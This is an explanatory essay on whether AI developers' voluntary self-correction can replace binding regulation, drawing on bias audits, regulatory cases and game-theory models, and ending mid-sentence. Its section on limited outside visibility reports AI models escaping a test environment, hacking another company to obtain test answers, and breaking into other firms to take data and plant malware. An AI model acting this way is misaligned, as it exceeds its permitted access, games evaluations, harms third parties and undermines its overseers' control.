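# Whether voluntary self-correction by AI developers can substitute for binding regulation

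## What self-correction and binding regulation mean

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often change them after researchers, journalists or users show that the systems are biased or harmful, without being told to by a court or regulator. This is self-correction. Binding regulation consists of legal duties backed by a regulator, a court or a penalty. People who agree that AI systems do harm still disagree about how far self-correction and companies' advance promises can replace binding regulation.

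A case from English social care shows the kind of decision a company faces. Over half of England's local authorities use large language models to support their social workers, including by summarising long case notes, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025). Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took notes on 617 older people from a London council and produced a second version of each in which only the gender differed. Two models from 2024 summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure. Google's Gemma wrote more, and more directly, about men's physical and mental health, and more often played down women's needs. Rickman did not measure care decisions, but councils allocate care by need, so a summary that understates a woman's illness could lead to her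 getting less help. After the study was published, no legal order required Google to respond. It could retrain the model, warn users, point to a newer version or do nothing.

### The terms

Self-correction is a change a developer makes to its own system or conduct after someone finds a problem, without a legal order. Google would be self-correcting if it retrained Gemma in response to Rickman's test. In an earlier example, LinkedIn added more diverse names to the data behind a name-prediction algorithm to reduce gender bias. That case comes from *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a study of what followed 1,060 reported AI incidents. Rickman's test was an external audit, which is a test of a system by people outside the company that built it, with or without the company's cooperation.

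In a voluntary commitment, a company publicly promises to act in a certain way, though no law requires it to make or keep the promise. One example is the accord that several AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Many of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. British egg producers did this after a salmonella scare in 1998. Their Lion mark requires vaccinated hens and independent farm audits, and it covers about 85 percent of British eggs, according to *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the UK government.

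Under co-regulation, industry writes or applies the rules and a public body can approve them, supervise them or penalise breaches. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, uses co-regulation for AI companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. As eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* explains, industry associations drafted the codes, the commissioner could register them only if they provided "appropriate community safeguards", and a company that defies a direction to comply risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The rules for companion chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026).

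New York City's law on hiring software is binding regulation that requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and to publish audit results. Civil liability is also law, but it works through claims that people bring after they have been injured. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI-written search answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

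McEntaggart and colleagues found that scholars and officials use "self-regulation" and "co-regulation" inconsistently, and they adopted a spectrum from an earlier typology. At one end, industry acts with little explicit role for the state. Further along, public authorities encourage or endorse a scheme, then give it statutory powers, and finally operate statutory rules jointly with industry. Some writers apply a stricter test for self-regulation. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), by BBB National Programs, an American self-regulatory body with an interest in the matter, discusses a 2026 US executive order that lets developers offer the government a short look at their models before release. It argues that this is not self-regulation, because accountability usually needs standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The provisions on codes of conduct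 in European media law (*Chapter II General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*) similarly require independent monitoring and effective sanctions. A safety policy that one company writes, applies and rewrites alone is self-regulation under the broad definition, but it fails both stricter tests.

### From a harm to a lasting remedy

Seven things have to happen for a harm to lead to a lasting remedy. Someone detects the harm, and someone publishes it. The company acknowledges it and changes the system. Someone checks the change, the change lasts, and competitors make it too.

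The difficulty of detecting a fault depends on the product. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, presented some groups of people as dangerous. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed this by typing "I'm alone with an African", and the system advised them on locking the door and calling emergency services. Anyone with a browser could have found that fault, but Gemma's was much harder to find because a woman who reads the summary of her own care notes cannot see the summary that a man with the same needs would have received. Rickman needed hundreds of confidential records and ethical approval to make the comparison.

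Outsiders can't press a company to fix a fault that only the company knows about. According to Xiao and colleagues, the design-software company Figma reviewed an AI feature that it suspected of replicating copyrighted designs, but it never fully disclosed what it found. Publication can also come late. Rickman's paper appeared in August 2025 and covered models from the year before, so a developer can easily answer, sometimes correctly, that a newer version behaves better.

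Acknowledgement fails when the company denies the fault or attributes it to someone or something else. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its automated driving system, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was to blame. A denial may be right, but outsiders without the company's data will struggle to tell whether it is.

Publicity does not guarantee a change either. Xiao and colleagues cite an analytics system from the consultancy McKinsey that stayed in use at the Rikers Island jail in New York after the news organisation ProPublica exposed its problems. Correcting Gemma poses a separate difficulty because users can download and run their own copies. Google can release a better version, but it cannot replace the copies already in use.

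It is hard to check whether a developer has corrected an AI system. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026), a researcher on search systems, reproduced a hostile answer about Muslims and got nothing comparable for Christians or Hindus, while other users reported harmful answers about other religions and identities. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly vary with place, time and user, and that Google may also be drawing at random from several possible answers. Within days, *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades* (Fraga, 2026), published on a Brazilian site that covers Google, reported a correction. But a user who typed the phrase again and saw a harmless reply could not know whether Google had repaired the system or the system had just produced a better answer that time.

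Changes that pass a check may still not last. Xiao and colleagues point out that companies have no duty to explain why they withdrew a feature or to keep it withdrawn, and that similar functions sometimes return in modified form. Old faults can also reappear in each new version of a model. Rickman's comparison shows that testing one company's product is a poor guide to another's, since one model showed the bias and the other did not on the same notes. Publicity falls on the company in the headline, and a rival with the same fault may escape notice until somebody tests its product too.

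If each of the seven steps in this chain succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, a harm would lead to a lasting, industry-wide remedy only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The 80% figure is invented, and the steps are not really independent, because a scandal big enough to force an apology also attracts people who will test the fix. But this compounding explains how one person can point to many real corrections and another to many unremedied harms, and both can be right.

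A law can apply to any part of the chain without covering all of it. New York's hiring law requires employers to publish audit results but, as Xiao and colleagues note, does not require them to correct a disparity that an audit reveals.

### Substantive fixes and surface fixes

A substantive fix removes the cause of a problem, holds over time and covers closely related cases. A surface fix removes the reported example but leaves the cause or the related cases in place. If Google had only blocked AI answers to the phrase "am alone with a muslim", a surface fix, the same advice could have reappeared for another group or wording. A substantive fix would correct whatever made the system treat a mention of someone's religion or nationality as a sign of danger. Taking down harmful output is still useful because it stops the immediate damage, as Xiao and colleagues accept, but similar harms may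 recur because the design flaw remains.

An American health-care algorithm shows what removing the cause of a bias involves. Hospitals used software from Optum, a UnitedHealth company, to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it passed over Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it selected. The software did not use race. It predicted future spending, and Black patients generated lower costs than white patients in the same state of health, so even an accurate forecast of cost understated their needs. Adjusting individual patients' scores would have left that mistake in place. The researchers changed what the algorithm predicted, from cost alone to a combination of health and cost, and cut the bias by 84 percent, according to HealthExec. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help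 from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers' retrained version proved that a substantive fix existed, but a company still has to put such a fix into its product. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* quotes an Optum spokesman as saying that developers should continually review and refine such algorithms, a sound principle that does not commit the company to this repair.

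### Goodwill or the threat of law

In the Optum case, New York's financial services and health departments sent UnitedHealth a letter about the algorithm, according to a 2019 report listed in the AI Incident Database. Anything the company did afterward may have been voluntary, a response to regulators, or both. The threat of law, meaning the effect on a company's conduct of a rule or penalty that it expects but does not yet face, makes it hard to tell what a company would have done by itself.

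Two cases from Australia show how hard it can be to separate self-correction from the effects of regulation. On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent a legal notice to Chai Research, which offers AI companions. By March 2026 the company had reported that it was restricting free access to companion chats and redirecting some harmful prompts as users typed them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research* (2026). Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, received a notice on the same day. It reported age checks and limits on open-ended chat that it "had made or intended to make", according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* (2026). The notice to Character Technologies asked for information and did not order these changes, so on a literal reading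 of the definition they count as self-correction. Yet the regulator was asking questions, enforceable codes were coming, and Character.AI already faced a negligence suit in the United States over the death of a user. It would be rash to credit the changes to goodwill, or to credit them all to the notice, since a company may have planned some of them before the notice arrived.

Research on other industries suggests that the threat of law matters, though it is less clear how. McEntaggart and colleagues call this threat the "shadow of authority". They cite Héritier and Eckert, who found that possible government action affected the strictness of an industry's self-regulation more than damaging publicity campaigns did. They also cite Short and Toffel's study of American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, in which close surveillance was associated with better performance on self-regulatory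 commitments, but explicit threats were not. If that holds for AI, a regulator may influence companies just by watching them, and an analyst who looks only for public ultimatums will attribute too much of the companies' behavior to goodwill.

The timing of a fix is weak evidence of whether it was voluntary. A company that acts before any regulator does has a better claim to have acted freely, but it may have anticipated regulation. Better evidence would be a fix that the company also applies in countries where no law threatens it, or keeps after the threat has passed.

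### Three meanings of "substitute"

Whether self-correction can substitute for binding regulation depends on what "substitute" means, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind.

Under *full replacement*, dealing with AI harms would be left to companies, their critics and their customers, with no law to back them. The Council of Europe's *Self- and Co-regulation* rejects this for the media sector, arguing that the state must keep the power to legislate and punish, and that softer forms of regulation can only complement it. An OECD (2015) report on 23 cases of industry self-regulation in consumer policy likewise treats such schemes as a complement to government action. Full replacement is also the hardest claim to prove. Companies would have to keep correcting themselves with no law in prospect, even against their own interests, and corrections they made while expecting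 a law do not prove that they would do so.

*Partial replacement* is the claim that self-correction is enough for some kinds of harm. It may be enough for Google's search answers, since millions of people can see them and complain, but probably not for summaries of confidential care notes, which few people can see. It is hard to tell in advance which harms self-correction can handle, because harms that nobody notices leave no record.

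A *stopgap* stands in until law arrives. BBB National Programs argues that new AI capabilities emerge faster than agencies can write rules, and in the meantime a voluntary fix need only be better than nothing. Existing law usually covers part of the gap. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has already used general consumer-protection law against companies that made unsubstantiated claims about their AI. A stopgap can also delay the law it stands in for. When British pub tenants complained that the companies that owned their pubs were taking advantage of them, the government asked the industry to regulate itself, later set a deadline, and gave it another chance when it missed that deadline. McEntaggart and colleagues report that the second chance brought no progress either, and the tenants got statutory protection only with the Pubs Code Regulations of 2016.

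## The case that public scrutiny and self-correction are enough

In its 2019 white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use" and would continue to be enough in "the vast majority of instances". It assumed that companies would still answer to existing law and to sector regulators, such as the agencies that oversee medical devices, so it was defending only a partial replacement for binding regulation. It mainly wanted guidance from governments, for instance on how to weigh competing ideas of fairness and on when a human must make the final decision.

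Google's white paper offered little evidence that self-regulation had succeeded. It gave examples and general reasons, but no count of the harms that companies had prevented or missed. It also described how societies had handled five earlier technologies. In genetic engineering, researchers at the Asilomar meeting agreed to restrict their own experiments. The other four cases, embryo research, nuclear technology, toxic chemicals and space exploration, all involved government restrictions or treaties.

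Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of face-analysis software from the MIT Media Lab, seems a natural example of public scrutiny at work. It used Facets, a Google program for visualising datasets, to examine how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ guessed the gender of a face. Google mentions the audit in the fairness section only in a box about its own tools against bias. Google credits it with having "helped to motivate the development of inclusive and ethical AI", but does not report whether any of the three companies fixed its product. The strongest form of the argument has to be found outside what Google wrote.

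### How scrutiny could discipline a developer

Google lists several ways to catch an AI system's mistakes: buttons for reporting bad output, rewards for people who find bugs, auditors, and red teams that attack a system to expose its faults. Defenders of self-correction can also point to many other people who watch developers for their own reasons. Researchers can publish their findings, and journalists can report on them. Employees often see a problem before anyone outside does, and they can speak up together. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier developers had signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatory list.

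Customers can take their business elsewhere. An English council that read the study of care notes could switch from Gemma to Llama 3, which had treated men and women alike. Investors lose money when customers leave, and competitors gain by pointing out each other's faults. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that another private company reported a way around the safety limits of Anthropic's model Claude Fable in mid-2026, and that the public learned of it from the press.

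Finally, agencies and courts can apply general law. That makes seven groups watching developers: researchers, journalists, employees, customers, investors, competitors and the authorities. If each had an independent 30% chance of catching a given fault, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. The 30% is invented, but the calculation shows why defenders of this view don't worry when one critic misses something. Only one group has to detect a fault, although a lasting remedy depends on every step from detection to repair succeeding.

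Exposure must also cost the developer something. A company that cares only about money will repair a fault before anyone reports it if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of exposure, L is what exposure would cost in lost sales and reputation, and C is the cost of the repair. If exposure would cost $10 million, the company will spend up to $3 million on a repair when a single watcher has a 30% chance of finding the fault, and up to about $9.2 million when all seven are watching. On this account, scrutiny also leads the company to repair faults that no outsider has found yet, because it knows that someone probably will.

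A published finding can also help people outside the company. Competitors can run the same test on their own products, and researchers can improve the test or look for the cause. Critics sometimes supply the fix themselves, as the researchers who retrained Optum's algorithm did. A regulator who inspects a product confidentially might get it fixed without anyone else learning from the result.

General law is supposed to deal with companies that ignore public scrutiny. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has defended this arrangement for years. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, a statement to a House committee, he lists laws that already apply to AI, including civil rights law, consumer protection, product liability and regulators' power to order recalls. Consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission already uses against unsubstantiated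 claims about AI, matters most to the argument because it can give a voluntary promise some legal force. In its summary of a study by Thierer, R Street calls such after-the-fact enforcement "an important backstop".

Thierer is arguing against new rules aimed at AI, so it counts in his favour when a company repairs its product for fear of a suit under existing consumer-protection law. He can accept the objection that such a company is not really correcting itself.

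### Speed, knowledge and flexibility

Gary Marchant, a professor who studies the governance of technology, has described a "pacing problem" in which innovation consistently moves faster than the rules meant to govern it, as BBB National Programs summarises his work. Google reportedly corrected hostile answers in its AI Overviews within days of complaints about them. Colorado passed a law on AI in 2024. By September 2025 it had still not taken effect, and legislators had voted to delay it because of its costs and confusing provisions, as Thierer told Congress in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). The comparison favours Google, since outsiders could not tell how thoroughly it had fixed the problem, and a statute covers far more than one search feature. Even so, a company can change a product in days, and a legislature can almost never change a law that fast.

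Developers also know their own systems better than officials do. Google describes eight safety mechanisms built into the AI that controls cooling in its data centres, such as a return to a neutral state whenever the AI breaks a safety limit. It is hard to imagine a legislator specifying these in advance. Companies can monitor their services at a large scale too. Between July and September 2018, YouTube removed 7.8 million videos, and its AI systems were the first to flag 81% of them. Companies can pool what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published technical papers on subjects from red teaming in 2023 to incident reporting in 2026.

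The argument from knowledge can favour federal over state regulation, rather than companies over government. Thierer says that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to supervise frontier models. He would give that task to federal bodies, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. His argument does not settle how much the federal government should require of developers.

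The argument from flexibility is stronger. In its section on fairness, Google points out that definitions of fairness conflict, and asks whether a lender should give loans at the same rate to two groups that repay at different rates. Suppose that 90 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in the other. A lender that could predict this perfectly might approve exactly those applicants, giving approval rates of 90% and 60%. If it instead approved 75 from each group, it would refuse 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who would not. A law that required one approach would forbid the other, and the better choice may differ between a mortgage and a student grant.

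Even a well-meant rule can make bias harder to find. To check whether a system treats racial groups differently, a developer may need to infer people's race, and Google notes that some privacy and discrimination laws make this difficult. A ban on inferring gender could also make it harder to produce results that are fair to women and men. The right amount of explanation also depends on the use. A restaurant that allocates tables by algorithm has little need to explain its decisions, but a prisoner whose parole depends on an algorithm has a strong claim to an explanation.

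In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) concludes that "one-size-fits-all" mandates are unlikely to work. He expects developers to improve through trial and error, and he wants them to aim to reduce risk because eliminating it would be unrealistic. Professional codes, audits and impact assessments would guide them as soft law, meaning standards that influence conduct but are not legally enforceable in themselves.

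Thierer welcomes audits in his study, but in his 2025 testimony he asks Congress to stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments to prevent algorithmic bias. States could still punish discrimination after it happened. His two views are consistent if companies and researchers will carry out enough audits voluntarily. If they will not, banning mandatory audits removes one way to discover the discrimination that states are supposed to punish.

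### The harm that early or badly drafted law can do

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer favours the "proactionary" principle, which permits a new technology until there is evidence of harm, over the precautionary principle, which restricts it until its makers show that it is safe. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, summarise his view as "permissionless innovation", with government limited to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself.

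Part of the reason is that people forecast technology badly. Writing in The Hill in 2021, Thierer predicted that AI's problems would probably differ from the ones people then expected, and urged policymakers to respond as problems developed. Winter and Bullock give an example from energy, where official forecasts of solar power were too low for more than a decade while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. A law based on a wrong forecast still imposes its costs, and may do nothing about the harm that arrives. But poor foresight is also a problem for a policy of waiting, since a serious harm could arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

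Badly designed liability rules could make AI less safe. Under joint liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the companies that contributed to the harm. Google argues that victims would sue the richest company, so smaller suppliers would have less reason to be careful. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it is usually the richest company involved, but the incentive it describes is real.

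Regulation can also weaken the competition that scrutiny depends on. Large companies can afford lawyers to interpret a complicated statute, and Thierer argues that small ones struggle. If compliance costs drive small companies out, customers have fewer alternatives when a large developer misbehaves. He adds that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the United States in 2025, including over 130 in New York, and that they define basic terms such as "high risk" differently. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, likewise calls such a patchwork costly and self-defeating, although his remedy is a federal statute that overrides state laws. In *Reason* magazine, Thierer cites Colorado as a warning against rushed drafting.

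Regulation of frontier models would also be difficult to enforce. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that verifying what AI developers are doing is much harder than verification was under earlier agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. However, he considers regulation of the domestic use of AI broadly feasible.

The Cato Institute worries most about political power. Liu (2026) explains in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that a June 2026 executive order set up the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models. The order described the review as voluntary. But when Anthropic widened access to Claude Fable, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not enforce that rule and shut the model down for weeks.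 Londoño calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. He expects any system of government approval before release to invite capture by industry, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. He thinks the informal version may be worse than a formal one because companies cannot see the standard they must meet or appeal the decision.

The case supports Londoño's distrust of unchecked official discretion. It is weaker evidence against legislation, and he concludes that Congress should pass a statute with clear limits. The case also does not show that scrutiny and self-correction work unaided. A private company and the press revealed the flaw, but government pressure took the model off the market.

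Londoño is more favorable to voluntary agreements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies accepted the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a plan for stronger internal controls and independent audits, in September 2026. The following month, Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but warned that it left questions unanswered. He is less tolerant of voluntary schemes that operate in private, an objection stated in the title of an August Cato release, *Cato’s Londoño: Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won’t Reassure Anyone*. This fits the rest of the case, because critics can only put pressure on a company over results they can see.

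### What the defenders concede

In 2019, Google made an exception for some contentious uses of AI, saying that relying on companies alone would be "inappropriate" because "to delegate such decisions to companies would be undemocratic". It meant uses that bring a major and irrevocable change in the scale of possible harm, and whose limits reasonable people disagree about. Its examples included new weapons, and applications that end people's ability to stay anonymous in a crowd or to trust what they see.

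This concession is about who has the right to decide, which a company's good record does not settle. A developer could fix every reported fault in its surveillance software and still have no authority to decide whether a city should be monitored. The exception may also be larger than it looked in 2019, now that anyone can make a convincing fake video.

Google later went further in *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, writing that "while self-regulation is vital, it is not enough" and accepting that governments should help to set boundaries, including by regulation. But it still wanted to limit the form of that regulation. Existing agencies would regulate particular uses of AI in their own sectors and compare each system with the human process it replaces, on the grounds that an imperfect system may save lives if the present method is worse. Organisations that use AI would assess the risks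 themselves, and regulators could ask to see the results.

Other developers have made similar concessions. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) says that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. In July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation, and all three supported independent testing, according to Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). By September, their companies were exploring an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

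The think-tank defenders also accept some new law. Thierer would consider "light-touch" federal rules on transparency or liability, and Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, favours light regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. None of them argues that self-correction can fully replace binding regulation. They disagree with advocates of regulation about how much scrutiny and general law can handle before legislators need to add anything.

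### What would have to be true

The case holds only if people outside a company can find the faults that matter, including those in systems only a few professionals use. These critics must also miss faults for different reasons. If seven critics all lack the same confidential data, they will miss the same faults, and the 92% in the example above falls towards 30%.

For public scrutiny and self-correction to be enough, exposure must hurt a company more than fixing the fault would, even when the people it harms are not its customers. Optum sold its software to hospitals, so the patients whom the algorithm passed over could not cancel the contract. A company that acts must remove the cause of the fault and keep the fix in later versions. Competitors must check their own products for the same fault, and researchers must build on the finding. Companies must also keep the promises they made in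 advance, even when that delays a launch or loses them money.

General law must then catch what scrutiny misses while compensation or a recall can still remedy the harm. New rules for AI must also either prevent little harm beyond what scrutiny would prevent, or impose burdens that outweigh the harm they prevent. If that last claim is false, regulation could be the better choice even if self-correction works fairly well.

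## The case that only binding rules align company and public interests

Advocates of binding regulation doubt that public exposure of a company's faults usually hurts the company as much as the faults hurt everyone else. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former assistant attorney general for antitrust, make this point in *The empty national AI policy framework* (Brookings, 2026). They blame online misinformation and the loss of privacy on business decisions that pushed risks and costs onto society while the companies kept the savings, and they expect many of the same companies to do this again with AI. They want an expert federal agency to set enforceable obligations, with remedies when companies break them.

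In September, Wheeler returned to the question of how the public could ensure that AI labs make decisions in its interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, 2026). Later that month, the White House announced its accord with AI companies, and President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Wheeler objected that the accord lets the companies decide how far their own oversight extends (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, went further and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

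### Why exposure may not be enough

The people harmed by an AI system are often not the ones who bought it. When a council uses AI to summarise an older woman's care notes, the developer's customer is the council, not the woman, just as Optum's patients were not its customers. A newspaper story about her may embarrass the developer, but the developer loses revenue only if the council cares enough to act.

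Outsiders also see little of what happens inside a developer. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, discuss two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three break-ins by its models at other companies, which nobody had noticed when they happened months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and the models took data from one company and left malware at another.

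Freedman and Hadfield argue that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required anyone to disclose them. This claim is a little too strong for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face's security team had spotted suspicious activity and could have gone public. The Anthropic case partly supports the defenders of scrutiny, since one company's disclosure prompted a rival to check itself. But the three companies that Anthropic's models broke into depended on Anthropic to look for the break-ins and tell them. Freedman and Hadfield point out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials. They support a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would license independent organisations to verify developers' safety frameworks.

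A company can also withdraw a promise. Frontier developers voluntarily let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, but can stop at any time, as Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that developers have already backslid on safety commitments.

Even a prompt and thorough repair cannot undo the harm a fault has already caused. If Google corrected Gemma tomorrow, that would not make up for the year a woman had already spent with too little help at home. The law can give her a claim to compensation. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, which Wheeler co-wrote, relies on the old duty of care, under which anyone who provides a good or service must anticipate and mitigate the harm it may do. Thierer also relies on existing liability law, so the two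 sides' main disagreement about redress is whether existing claims are enough.

The last objection is about who sets the limits. Wheeler and Baer want democratic institutions to write the rules, and OpenAI agrees that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. AI executives have offered the G7 governments a shared framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised accepting it only if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, place exclusive self-regulation somewhere between "naïveté and hubris" and also want those affected by AI to have a voice in the rules.

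Some proposed binding rules would not cover the harms that bias auditors find. Beier and MacCarthy would license frontier models after independent audits, but at least initially only for cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would likewise check for catastrophic risks. Neither scheme would have detected the bias in Gemma's summaries. Beier and MacCarthy would leave such harms to state consumer protection and injury law, much as Thierer would.

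### The incentive to fix a fault

The defenders of scrutiny expect a company to repair a fault when the expected cost of exposure is greater than the cost of the repair. The possibility of a legal penalty adds a second term. A company that cares only about money will fix a fault if

c < qR + pF

where c is the cost of the fix, q is the chance of public exposure, R is the loss from exposure, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. Society wants the fix whenever c < H, where H is the harm that the fault does. H is missing from the company's condition. The harm matters to the company only if it makes exposure or a penalty more likely or more expensive.

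Suppose a fix costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of harm. Exposure would cost the company $50 million, and a penalty would cost it $60 million. These invented figures show how the company's decision can differ from the one society would want. The last row of the table reduces the harm to $4 million and leaves the other figures unchanged.

| Situation | q | p | Company's expected loss, qR + pF ($ million) | Does the company fix it? | Does society want the fix? |
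|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little scrutiny, no law | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Heavy scrutiny, no law | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Little scrutiny, enforced law | 0.1 | 0.3 | 23 | Yes | Yes |
| Little scrutiny, rarely enforced law | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5.6 | No | Yes |
| Little scrutiny, enforced law, harm of only $4 million | 0.1 | 0.3 | 23 | Yes | No |

With these numbers, scrutiny works without any law once the chance of exposure passes 20%. A legislature could therefore get companies to make the fix without fining them, by requiring them to disclose incidents or test results. Such a rule would be binding, but much of its effect would come from the public's reaction.

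An unenforced law achieves almost nothing. When the chance of exposure is 10%, the company acts only if the chance of a penalty exceeds 8.3%. The chance of a penalty depends on inspectors and budgets as well as on the statute. Third Way considers the federal testing centre's $15 million budget too small to assess frontier models reliably and systematically.

A regulator that learns of faults only from the newspapers could penalise at most the 10% that become public, and it would have to penalise more than five in six of those to pass the 8.3% threshold. This is a good reason to give a regulator its own powers of inspection. Without them, a law can depend on the same journalists and researchers that self-correction depends on.

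Law can also force repairs that are not worth making. In the last row of the table, the company spends $10 million to prevent $4 million of harm, so society loses $6 million. Beier and MacCarthy make a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act, saying it set thresholds by computing power instead of actual risk. Publicity can also lead to repairs that are not worth making, because the number of people who laugh at an answer is a poor measure of how many it might hurt. In 2024 Google's AI answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and the company changed the feature after the story went viral.

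A flat penalty can be too small as well. A company facing an expected loss of $23 million would not make a $30 million repair, even though the repair would prevent $40 million of harm. To align the company's decision with the public interest, the penalty would have to rise to about $117 million, which would bring the expected loss to roughly $40 million (0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 117). Damages that grow with the harm come closer to this than a fixed fine does, if victims can find out and prove what happened.

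### Two rival developers

A developer that wants to do more safety work may fear that its competitors will do less. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company with stricter standards than its rivals "simply falls behind them".

Imagine two developers that share a market worth $60 million. Safety work costs each of them $10 million. If both do it, or neither does, they split the market equally. If only one skips it, that developer launches sooner and takes $45 million of the market. But each developer that skips it costs both of them an expected $8 million, because an accident at one company damages trust in the other. The table gives each developer's profit in millions of dollars.

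| | B does safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does safety work** | A: 20, B: 20 | A: −3, B: 37 |
| **A skips it** | A: 37, B: −3 | A: 14, B: 14 |

Whatever B does, A earns $17 million more by skipping the safety work. The same is true for B, so both skip it. Each then earns $14 million instead of the $20 million it would earn if both did it, and the table doesn't include harm to the public.

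A 30% chance of a $60 million penalty for skipping the work would change this. The expected penalty of $18 million is slightly more than the $17 million that either developer gains by skipping it, so both do the work and both end up richer. Companies therefore have a self-interested reason to ask for regulation, which may help explain why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support independent testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as a departure from the industry's habit of reporting on itself. Large companies may also welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford, so their support does not prove that they want regulation for this reason.

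A law that binds only one developer makes that developer worse off. If A faces the penalty and B is in a country with no such law, A does the safety work and loses $3 million while B earns $37 million. Fauchet therefore wants a global agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain capability limits until they can better understand and monitor their systems. Fauchet wants the leading companies to first agree on such limits and a way to verify them, then take the agreement to governments.

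The game also assumes that a developer loses customers by making its product safer. If customers can see a fault and care about it, the safer product may attract them instead, in which case the developer needs no law to make it careful.

### Pledges with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a longer race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They used evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. In their main example, two safe developers would take about 100 rounds to build a dominant AI product. The developers share a small income in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, split if they tie. Safe development costs 1 per round. Unsafe development costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything the unsafe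 developer has gained.

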